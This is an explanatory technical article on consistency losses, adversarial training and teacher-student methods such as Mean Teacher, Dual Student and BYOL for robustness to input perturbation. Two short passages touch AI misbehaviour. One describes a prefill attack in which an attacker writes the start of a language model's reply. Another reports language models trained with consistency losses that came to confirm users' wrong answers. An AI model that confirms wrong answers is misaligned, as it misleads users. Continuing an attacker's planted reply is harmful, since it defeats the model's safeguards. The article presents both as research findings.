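# Consistency losses and dual-network training for robustness to input perturbation

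## Perturbed inputs, robustness and invariance

A consistency loss is a term in a neural network's training objective that penalises the network when its output for an altered input differs from a target output, usually the output for the unaltered input. In dual-network training, a second network supplies the target. Researchers use consistency losses to help image classifiers withstand noise, blur and deliberate attack, and to help language models give the same answer when someone adds an irrelevant cue to a question. Much of the theory comes from image classification, where the basic ideas are easiest to state.

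### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes an input x, an array of colour values, and computes one number for each possible class. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the prediction is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also needs a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss here is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images.

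A perturbation δ added to the clean input x gives the perturbed input x′ = x + δ. No classifier should withstand every change, since a large enough one can turn an image of a cat into an image of a horse. Researchers fix a perturbation set, which contains the changes the model should withstand. For small images, the most common choice lets each colour value change by at most 8/255 of its range. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this allows eight levels up or down, which is hard to see. The set contains every δ whose entries are all at most ε = 8/255 in absolute value (an ℓ∞ bound).

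The bound allows only a small change to each value, but it permits a vast number of images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values per image. With up to 17 settings for each value, one photograph can have 17^3072 permitted versions, a number of almost 3,800 digits, so no test can check them all. The bound is also only a proxy for whether two images look the same to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) acknowledged this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* when they adopted the bound and called for better notions of similarity.

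### Noise, augmentation, corruption and attack

Several kinds of alteration go under the name of perturbation, and a model that copes with one may fail completely on another.

- **Random noise** is a δ drawn from a fixed distribution, with no reference to the model.
- **Data augmentation** happens during training. The developer crops or mirrors the training images at random and keeps their labels, which gives the model more variety to learn from.
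- **Natural corruption** is the damage that weather, cameras and file compression do. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, simulated 15 types, among them fog, motion blur and JPEG artefacts, at five severities each. They discouraged training on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how models handle damage that is new to them.
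- **Adversarial perturbation** is a δ that someone chooses by optimisation, against a particular model, to make it err. The result is an adversarial example.

According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, the main difference is that accuracy under corruption is an average over alterations that occur with some frequency in the world, while accuracy under attack depends on the worst alteration in the set, however rare.

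Robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial attack can differ greatly. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used standard training on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which then classified 94.85% of clean test images correctly. They added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 per colour value, slightly less than 8/255, to the images it had classified correctly. On average, the prediction stayed correct in 97.64% of cases. Under a strong attack, the network's accuracy was 0%. Training on noisy images raised the 97.64% to 99.12% but left accuracy under strong attack at practically 0%.

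### Finding a bad perturbation

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic method for finding adversarial examples. The name is a little misleading, since the procedure climbs the loss.

1. Start from the clean image plus a random δ inside the perturbation set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value, its sign shows whether raising that value would raise the loss.
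3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the set: wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

One round is the update x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection and ∇L is the gradient from step 2. A single large step gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

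The loss is an irregular function of the image, so PGD could stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

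minimise over the weights θ the average of [ max over δ in the perturbation set of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to generate new adversarial examples at each training step. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps in training and obtained a network that correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training.

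Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their ResNet-18. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy to 83.83% and raised its accuracy under strong attack from zero to 46.34%. The adversarially trained network also handled random noise better than the network trained on noise. Each pass through the training data took 30 seconds instead of 3.

Training with one-step attacks takes less compute but can cause catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero within a few passes over the training data, while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Robust overfitting is a separate problem that develops more slowly and also occurs when training with full PGD.

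Robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on the training images still rises. In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can because test performance tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this practice is harmful in adversarial training. In their CIFAR-10 run with a perturbation bound of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with a bound of 4/255.

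Rice and colleagues' remedy was to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. With this change alone, plain adversarial training matched the published result of TRADES, a well-known method built on a consistency loss. A comparison between two training methods therefore means little unless the stopping point is chosen in the same way for both. Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose theirs, which probably inflates their best results somewhat.

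The cause remains unsettled. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the explanations offered so far do not point to a fundamental limitation of adversarial training, and that much of the work proposes heuristic fixes. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still considers robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

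### Why AutoAttack is the usual test

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists in the perturbation set or the attack missed it. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two faults in the usual PGD test. One is the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others. The other is cross-entropy itself. Its gradient with respect to the image is

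(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

If the model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this. The scaling raises the measured accuracy under PGD without changing any of the model's predictions or making it more robust.

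Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to cross-entropy;
- the same procedure applied to a ratio of differences between logits, which rescaling does not affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

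An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks is useful because some models resist one but not another. One CIFAR-10 model classified 79.67% of images correctly under the first attack alone, but only 40.22% under all four.

Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 published models without random components. Accuracy was lower than reported for all but one of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. One defence with a reported accuracy of 31.4% fell to zero. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

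### Accuracy and invariance are different things

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation set. Invariance means that a perturbation does not change an output or internal representation, whether or not the output is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure of stability under small perturbations, the probability that f(x′) = f(x), is a measure of invariance because it does not use the true label.

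Suppose an invented model faces 100 test images, and an attacker tries to change its prediction on each.

| | Prediction unchanged | Prediction changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean image | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is 85%, robust accuracy 50% and invariance 58%. Invariance is higher than robust accuracy because it also counts the eight images to which the model gives the same wrong answer before and after perturbation. If training made the other seven wrong answers stable too, invariance would rise to 65% and robust accuracy would stay at 50%. Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images from their noise measure because they do not consider being "robustly wrong" a useful kind of robustness, so they divide by the number of correctly classified images. Their rule would give 50 out of 85, or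 59%, for the table, so the denominator of a published percentage is worth checking.

The extreme case is a classifier that labels every input "cat". No perturbation can change its prediction, so it is perfectly invariant. On a test set with ten classes of equal size, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training led small networks to predict one fixed class, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

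Large networks avoid that outcome but still tend to lose some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with conventionally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. On average, robust models had lower clean accuracy than baselines of the same or a related architecture, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These are rough estimates, since about half of the baselines come from a related architecture and the newest robust model dates from 2024. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable.

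### The general objective

All this raises a question that Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, put in similar terms: how can a model become invariant only to changes that do not matter, and keep its ability to tell classes apart? Most of the methods that try have an objective of this form:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x′), t)

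The first term is the classification loss, which some methods compute on x′ as well or instead. The second is the consistency loss, where t is the target output, D is one of several possible distances and λ is the consistency weight.

An invented example shows the effect of λ, the weight on the consistency loss. A classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the input, has a classification loss of log 10, about 2.3, and a consistency loss of zero. A useful model might have a classification loss of 0.5 and a consistency loss of 0.4. At λ = 1 the useful model has the lower total, 0.9 against 2.3. At λ = 6 its total is 2.9, so the constant classifier has the lower total, a degenerate solution known as collapse. Information about which changes matter has to come from the choice of perturbation set and from the target, because the formula contains none.

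In the simplest arrangement, the target t is the model's own output on the clean input, f(x). A second network can provide a target that changes less between training steps, for instance by keeping a running average of the first network's weights. If the second network is a teacher trained separately on clean images, it can also provide accurate outputs that the first network would struggle to produce while learning to withstand attack.

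## What a consistency loss measures

The term D(f(x′), t) in the general objective is a single number. Three choices determine what it measures: how the developer makes the perturbed input, which quantity the loss compares, and which distance it uses. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a formula that contains all three:

consistency loss = average over x, τ₁ and τ₂ of d( f_θ(x, τ₁), f_θ(x, τ₂) )

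Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the same input x, f_θ is whatever the loss compares in a model with weights θ, and d is the distance. Usually τ₁ leaves the input clean and τ₂ perturbs it. The formula contains no true label, and neither side counts as the correct one. Africa and Mani also list a fourth choice, how to enforce agreement. Using a consistency loss settles that choice, but some methods in their study instead sample several answers, select one and train on it without computing a distance.

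### Making the perturbed input

The perturbations in training determine which differences the model learns to ignore. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, trained image classifiers to withstand changes in texture, rotation and contrast. For rotation, they made the perturbed images in two ways. In one, they rotated every image by 60°, assuming that a model that handles the extremes will also handle the angles in between. In the other, they tried angles from 0° to 60° in 15° steps and kept the one with the highest loss, much as in adversarial training.

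A ResNet-34 trained without either method classified 45.4% of images correctly, averaged over rotations of up to 60° in both directions. Training with the fixed rotation raised this to 66.5%, and training with the worst-case rotation raised it to 71.1%. But in a network designed specifically to handle rotation, the worst-case rotation gave lower accuracy than the fixed one, 57.7% compared with 65.1%.

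A loss can also compare two perturbed inputs. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier remedies for robust overfitting and found losses between a clean and an adversarial input, between two adversarial inputs, and between two clean inputs. Comparing two clean inputs makes sense only if different networks process them, since otherwise the distance would be zero.

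### Labels, probabilities, logits and features

A network computes internal features layer by layer, turns the last of them into logits, turns the logits into probabilities, and outputs a label. A consistency loss can penalize disagreement at any of these stages.

| Quantity compared | Perfect agreement rules out | Perfect agreement still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Final label | a different predicted class | any change in confidence that leaves the same class on top |
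| Probabilities | any change in confidence | the same constant added to every logit; different features |
| Logits | any change in the logits, including a shared constant | different features that the last layer maps to the same logits |
| Features just before the logits | any change in what the last layer receives | differences in earlier layers that later layers cancel out |

Agreement lower in the table guarantees agreement above it, but the reverse does not hold. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 4 and 3. If the last layer computes a logit by adding two features, feature values of 3 and 1 produce the same logit as 1 and 3. A model can therefore give identical probabilities for a clean and a perturbed image while representing them quite differently internally.

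Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) observed this in language models in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained with one loss on outputs and three on internal states, and tracked all four in every run. Training on any one internal loss also lowered the other two, while training on the output loss mostly lowered only that loss.

Final labels are a poor basis for a loss because they change in jumps. A small change in the weights usually leaves the label the same, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. A developer can instead take the label predicted for the clean input and train the model to predict it for the perturbed input with ordinary cross-entropy. This gives a usable gradient but discards the uncertainty in the clean prediction, so a target of 51% cat and 49% dog becomes 100% cat.

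The choice between logits and probabilities matters most for confident predictions. With three classes, logits of 10, 0 and 0 and logits of 15, 0 and 0 both give the first class a probability above 0.9999. The squared distance between the logits is 25, while the distance between the probabilities is almost zero. A loss on logits therefore still pushes the two outputs together when a loss on probabilities has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues preferred logits and report, without giving figures, that using probabilities or the features one layer earlier gave substantially worse results.

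Requiring stricter agreement does not always make a consistency loss more useful. Some attackers write the first words of a language model's reply, hoping the model will continue from there. Gautam and colleagues point out that each position in such a model can draw only on earlier positions, so the internal states over the user's prompt are identical with and without the attacker's words. A consistency loss on those states is therefore zero from the start and cannot train the model to resist the attack.

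### Distances

Suppose the clean input gives p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and horse, and the perturbed input gives q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The table shows five ways of measuring the disagreement, using natural logarithms.

| Distance | Formula | Value here | Upper limit for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Σ (p_i − q_i)² | 0.18 | 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) | Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i) | 0.208 | none |
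| Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q, p) | Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) | 0.234 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), with m = (p + q)/2 | 0.054 | log 2, about 0.693 |
| Cosine distance | 1 − Σ p_i q_i / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) | 0.181 | 1 |

For squared error, cat and dog each contribute 0.3², or 0.09, and horse contributes nothing. For KL(p, q), cat contributes 0.7 × log(0.7/0.4) = 0.39173 and dog contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.18326, for a total of 0.20847. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the midpoint m is (0.55, 0.35, 0.1), and the result is the average of KL(p, m), which is 0.057, and KL(q, m), which is 0.051.

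Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the order of its arguments because the first distribution supplies the weights in the sum. KL(target, output) becomes large when the output gives almost no probability to a class that the target considers likely. KL(output, target) becomes large when the output gives substantial probability to a class that the target all but excludes. Take a target of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), which is undecided between cat and dog but confident that the picture shows no horse:

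| Output for the perturbed input | KL(target, output) | KL(output, target) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which drops the dog | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), which brings in the horse | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Which output counts as worse depends on the direction. Papers also use different orders. Zhang and colleagues put the trained network's output first, whereas TRADES puts the clean output first.

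When the target p is the first argument, KL(p, q) equals the cross-entropy −Σ p_i log q_i minus the entropy of p. In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.010 and the entropy is 0.802. The entropy depends only on p, so both losses have the same gradient if training treats the target as a constant. The only practical difference is that when the outputs agree perfectly, KL divergence is zero but cross-entropy is still 0.802, which someone reading a training log could mistake for a failure.

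Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, and it stays finite even if one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that has nonzero probability under the other. Gautam and colleagues chose it for this reason when they compared attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word.

Cosine distance compares only the direction of two vectors, which is why researchers use it mainly for features. On logits, it would miss differences in scale that change the predicted probabilities. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) point the same way, so their cosine distance is zero, but the softmax probability of the top class is 0.67 for the first and 0.87 for the second.

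Wang and colleagues compared several of these distances on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under the worst transformation in each set, with clean accuracy in brackets. Plain augmentation means training on the perturbed images and their labels without a consistency loss.

| Transformation | Plain augmentation | Squared error | Cosine | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 76.5% (86.3%) | 79.4% (82.0%) | 76.8% (86.8%) | 75.6% (84.6%) |
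| Rotation | 49.0% (81.1%) | 51.1% (78.1%) | 47.0% (80.7%) | 46.6% (80.4%) |
| Contrast | 77.7% (85.2%) | 83.4% (86.9%) | 80.7% (89.6%) | 79.5% (83.4%) |

Squared error did best under the worst transformation in all three cases, but it lowered clean accuracy in two of them. The comparison somewhat favours the consistency losses, because the researchers tried eight weights for each and kept the one with the highest worst-case accuracy, while plain augmentation has no weight to tune. The researchers also applied their losses to logits, which makes this a doubtful test of KL divergence, because KL divergence compares probability distributions.

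Other distances work better in other settings. For internal states of a small language model, Gautam and colleagues found that cosine distance reduced the influence of misleading cues much more than squared error did. The best distance probably depends on the quantity being compared.

### The consistency weight

A very large consistency weight λ pushes the model towards collapse, as in the earlier constant classifier example. Wang and colleagues note that a very small λ has no effect.

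A weight can only be interpreted together with the distance it multiplies. Wang and colleagues searched weights between 10⁻⁷ and 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 30 for a ResNet-18 and 10 for a larger network. Both groups used squared error, but Wang and colleagues applied it to logits, which can easily differ by several units, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to probabilities, where the distance can never exceed 2. Averaging over the three classes in the example instead of summing turns 0.18 into 0.06, so the weight has to triple to compensate.

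Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses for attention and found that their values differed by four to five orders of magnitude, from hundreds for some squared errors to about 0.01 for Jensen-Shannon divergence. Africa and Mani multiply their loss on internal activations by 10⁻⁴ to prevent numerical overflow, because individual activations can exceed 300.

No fixed scaling factor makes the two losses match, because their ratio depends on the predictions. In the example with p and q, KL(p, q) is about 1.2 times the squared error. For two confident and opposite predictions, (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), it is about 2.4 times the squared error (4.45 against 1.88). A weight that balances the two losses on mild disagreements will therefore make KL divergence about twice as large as the squared error on severe ones like this.

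This affects how much one can conclude from comparisons between distances. Zhang and colleagues added squared error and KL divergence in turn to adversarial training and found that squared error gave higher robust accuracy, less robust overfitting and lower clean accuracy. Their direct comparison kept all other settings the same, including the weight on the consistency loss. Squared error may be the better distance for this purpose, or it may have had a stronger effect on training at that weight. A fair test would tune the weight for each distance and compare the full range of clean and robust accuracies.

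The balance also shifts during training. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient of each term and found that the classification loss dominated early on, while the consistency loss dominated after the 100th of 200 passes through the data.

### Consistency or labels

A simpler way to use perturbed inputs is to add them to the training set under their true labels. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the two approaches. With one perturbed copy x′ of each input, the objectives are:

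with labels: Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), y)

with consistency: Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ D(f(x), f(x′))

The label y is missing from the consistency term, so a developer can compute that term on unlabelled data as well. Yang and colleagues asked whether it has an advantage even when every input has a label, and proved that it does in linear regression. Let the model have d input variables and N training examples, let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and let the perturbations alter d_aug independent directions without changing the correct answer. The expected excess error is then

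with consistency: (d − d_aug) σ² / N

with labels: (d − d_aug + d′) σ² / N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug

Their simulation had 30 variables, only five of which affected the answer, and 50 examples with a noise variance of 1. In one version, the perturbation doubled some of the 25 irrelevant variables and reversed the sign of the others. A model whose predictions stay the same under these changes must give all 25 a coefficient of zero, which leaves five coefficients to estimate and an expected error of 5/50, or 0.1. Training with labels leaves all 30 coefficients free. Each perturbed copy has the same noisy label as its original, so the model can still use irrelevant variables to fit the noise. According to the formula, its error is between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the perturbation.

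The proof assumes that the perturbation never changes the correct answer and that the model enforces consistency exactly, as if λ were infinite. When Yang and colleagues let the perturbation alter variables that affected the answer, exact consistency was no longer appropriate. In one such case the best weight was 3.2, and with a suitable weight the consistency loss still beat training with labels.

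The theorem also doesn't cover the case where the clean prediction is wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, but the model assigns the clean image probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and predicts a dog. It assigns the perturbed image (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and happens to predict a cat. These are the earlier numbers in a different order, so KL(target, output) is again 0.208, and the loss penalizes the model even though its prediction on the perturbed image is correct.

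With the target held constant, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits for the perturbed image is output minus target, or (0.3, −0.3, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit. Cross-entropy with the true label has the gradient (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit. If the developer uses both losses on the perturbed image and weights the consistency loss by λ, the gradient for the cat logit is −0.5 + 0.3λ. The cat logit rises at λ = 1 but falls when λ is above about 1.67, because the mistaken target then has more effect on it than the true label.

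A classification loss on the clean image can correct this over time, because correcting the clean prediction also corrects the target. This does not happen on unlabelled data. Africa and Mani encountered the problem in language models. They had trained the models to confirm users' correct answers, but the models then confirmed wrong answers too. The models' replies to clean prompts often had the same fault, and consistency training tended to make it more common.

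## How the second network supplies the target

In the last example, a mistaken clean prediction pulled a correct output towards the wrong class because training treated the target as a constant. Training can also change the target or take it from a different network. These choices determine which of two disagreeing outputs changes, how long a mistake in the target lasts, and how much computation the method needs.

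### Five arrangements

In every arrangement, a training step changes the student's weights θ by the same rule, where η is the learning rate:

θ ← θ − η ∇_θ [ L(f_θ(x), y) + λ D(f_θ(x′), t) ]

The arrangements differ in where the target t comes from. In the table, φ stands for the weights of a second network, and m, called the decay, is a number just below 1.

| Arrangement | Target t | What happens to the target |
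|---|---|---|
| One network, gradients through both passes | f_θ(x) | the gradient also flows through t, so the loss moves it |
| One network with a stop-gradient | f_θ(x), as a constant | the next step recomputes it with the new θ |
| Averaged teacher | f_φ(x), as a constant | φ ← mφ + (1 − m)θ after each step |
| Frozen teacher | f_φ(x), as a constant | φ never changes |
| Two networks trained together | f_φ(x), as a constant | φ ← φ − η ∇_φ [ L(f_φ(x), y) + λ D(f_φ(x′), f_θ(x)) ], with f_θ(x) as a constant |

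A stop-gradient on the clean output prevents the loss from pulling it toward the perturbed output. Suppose the clean output is z = 2, the perturbed output is z′ = 4 and the loss is (z′ − z)². The gradient is 4 for z′ and −4 for z. If gradients flow through both passes, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives z′ = 3.6 and z = 2.4. Further steps bring both to 3, which makes the clean output worse if it was correct. With a stop-gradient on z, the first step also gives z′ = 3.6, but z stays at 2 and z′ eventually reaches 2.

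Using a stop-gradient on each side in turn does not help, because both numbers would still end at 3. Chen and He (2020) point out in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that the loss ½D(z′, constant z) + ½D(z, constant z′) has half the gradient of the symmetric loss.

In a real network, z and z′ depend on the same weights, so a step that lowers z′ usually changes z too. A stop-gradient removes only the consistency loss's gradient through the clean output. That gradient can work against the classification loss, which is a form of gradient conflict.

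The next table shows how many forward and backward passes the consistency loss requires for one pair of inputs. A forward pass computes an output, while a backward pass computes the gradient and takes roughly twice as long.

| Arrangement | Forward passes | Backward passes | Weights in memory | Drift of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients through both passes | 2 | 2 | one set | changes at every step, partly because the loss pulls it |
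| Stop-gradient | 2 | 1 | one set | changes at every step, through the shared weights |
| Averaged teacher | 2 | 1 | two sets, one without gradients | follows the student after a delay |
| Frozen teacher | 2, or 1 with stored targets | 1 | two sets, or one with stored targets | none |
| Two networks together | 4 | 2 | two sets, both with gradients | as far as the other network moves |

Stored targets work only if the clean images stay the same, since every new random crop needs a new target. An averaged or frozen teacher adds relatively little computation to adversarial training, because it needs only one forward pass, while a ten-step attack already takes ten forward and ten backward passes. Training two networks together still takes a lot of computation, because each may need its own adversarial examples.

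FARE, a method for image-text encoders, uses a frozen teacher trained on clean inputs, while adversarial distillation usually uses one trained on adversarial examples. LBGAT instead trains a teacher on clean inputs at the same time as the robust student.

### From Siamese networks to Mean Teacher

In 1994, researchers were already using two copies of a network with shared weights to verify signatures. According to Chen and He, these Siamese networks usually compared different images, with labels marking which ones matched. A consistency loss instead compares two versions of the same image.

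Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, used such a loss for training sets where only some images are labelled. Their Π-model processes each image twice, with different random shifts, noise and dropout (switching off parts of the network at random). It penalises the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities. With labels for 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the error rate fell from 34.85% to 12.36%.

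Laine and Aila also tried using a running average of the network's past predictions for each image as the target. This made training about twice as fast, because each image needed only one evaluation, and gave an error rate of 12.16%. But each target changed only once per epoch (one full pass through the training data), so new information reaches the targets slowly on a large dataset.

*Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) introduced Mean Teacher, which averages the weights instead of the predictions so that the teacher can improve after every step. Mean Teacher treats the target as a constant, whereas the Π-model sends gradients through both passes. The table gives the paper's error rates on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with 73,257 training images.

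| Labelled images | Labels only | Π-model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| 500 | 16.88% | 6.83% | 4.18% |
| All | 2.75% | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The averaged teacher helped greatly when labels were scarce but gave no advantage over the Π-model when every image was labeled. Adversarial training usually has labels for every image, so these results give little reason to expect a large benefit there.

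The decay m determines how far back the teacher's average of the student's weights reaches. Expanding the update rule shows that the student's weights from k steps ago have a coefficient of (1 − m)m^k. At m = 0.999, this coefficient is 0.001 for the current weights and half that for weights 693 steps old. The average age is m/(1 − m), or 999 steps. The last 1,000 steps contribute about 63% of the total, and the last 3,000 about 95%. With batches of 128 images, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps, so 1,000 steps take about 2.6 epochs.

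At m = 0.99, the average age is only 99 steps. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 early in training, so that the student's poor early weights would soon have little effect on the teacher, and 0.999 later, when the student was improving more slowly.

### The objection behind Dual Student

An averaged teacher can correct its student only while the two differ. Suppose one of the student's weights changes by a constant amount v per step. At m = 0.999, the teacher's copy settles 999v behind it. As training converges, v approaches zero and so does the gap.

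Ke, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dual Student* that the averaged teacher in Mean Teacher becomes too similar to the student. They measured the distance between the two on CIFAR-10 and found that it approached zero, while two independently trained networks stayed further apart. If the student consistently misclassifies an image, the averaged teacher will probably make the same mistake and then reinforce it. Tarvainen and Valpola had already called this danger confirmation bias.

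Ke and colleagues replaced the teacher with a second student that starts from different random weights. Penalising all disagreement between the two did not work, because the students learned each other's wrong answers and became too alike. A student therefore acts as teacher only for images on which its prediction is stable, meaning that it predicts the same class for two slightly different versions of the image and at least one of those predictions exceeds a confidence threshold.

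Suppose the threshold is 0.8. Student A gives "cat" a probability of 0.92 on one version and 0.88 on the other. Student B gives "cat" 0.55 on one version and prefers "dog" on the other. Only A is stable, so the loss moves B's predictions towards A's. If both were stable, the student whose two predictions differed less would supply the target. If neither were stable, this loss would be zero.

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, Ke and colleagues report an error rate of 12.39%, compared with an earlier result of 16.84%. But their rule measures only stability, so a student that confidently predicts the same wrong class for both versions of an input still qualifies as a teacher.

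### Why outputs can collapse

A model that multiplies its input by a single weight w shows the effect of shared weights. With w = 2, a clean input of 1 gives an output of 2, and a perturbed input of 2 gives an output of 4. For any w, the consistency loss is (2w − w)², or w². Gradient descent therefore takes w to zero, where both outputs are zero and contain no information about the input.

A stop-gradient does not prevent the collapse. It holds the target still during each step, but the step lowers w, which lowers the next target. An averaged teacher only delays the collapse, because its weight follows w down. A frozen teacher with a weight of 2 keeps the target at 2, so training ends at w = 1, where the perturbed output matches the target.

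Labels also help, because a constant output cannot match different labels. If the correct output for the clean input is 2, the total loss with gradients through both passes is (w − 2)² + λw². Its minimum is at w = 2/(1 + λ), which is 1 for λ = 1 but only 0.2 for λ = 9. Labels protect the model as long as the consistency weight λ is moderate. Laine and Aila had to raise the weight slowly from zero over the first 80 epochs, because otherwise the Π-model easily became stuck in a solution with no meaningful classification.

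### BYOL and SimSiam

Self-supervised learning uses no labels. Many earlier methods avoided collapse by pushing the outputs for different images apart. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) showed that collapse could be avoided without doing so.

"Bootstrap Your Own Latent" builds on an experiment with a frozen teacher whose weights were random. A student was trained to match the teacher's outputs on ImageNet and then frozen. A linear classifier trained with labels on the student's features reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 1.4% on the teacher's own features. A student can therefore learn better features than its teacher's, which suggested repeating the procedure with ever better teachers.

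Their method, BYOL, does this continuously:

1. Make two randomly altered versions of an image.
2. Pass one through the student and the other through an averaged teacher.
3. Pass the student's output through a predictor, a small extra network that tries to predict the teacher's output.
4. Update the student and predictor to reduce the distance between prediction and target.
5. Update the teacher's average.

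BYOL also swaps the two versions and adds the resulting loss. Chen and He's simpler method, SimSiam, keeps the predictor but has no averaged teacher. The target comes from the same network, with a stop-gradient. Removing components from each method gave these results on ImageNet, where random guessing gives 0.1%:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BYOL | 72.5% |
| BYOL without the predictor | 0.2% |
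| BYOL without averaging | 0.3% |
| BYOL without averaging, with a faster-learning predictor | 66.5% |
| SimSiam | 67.7% |
| SimSiam without the predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam without the stop-gradient | 0.1% |

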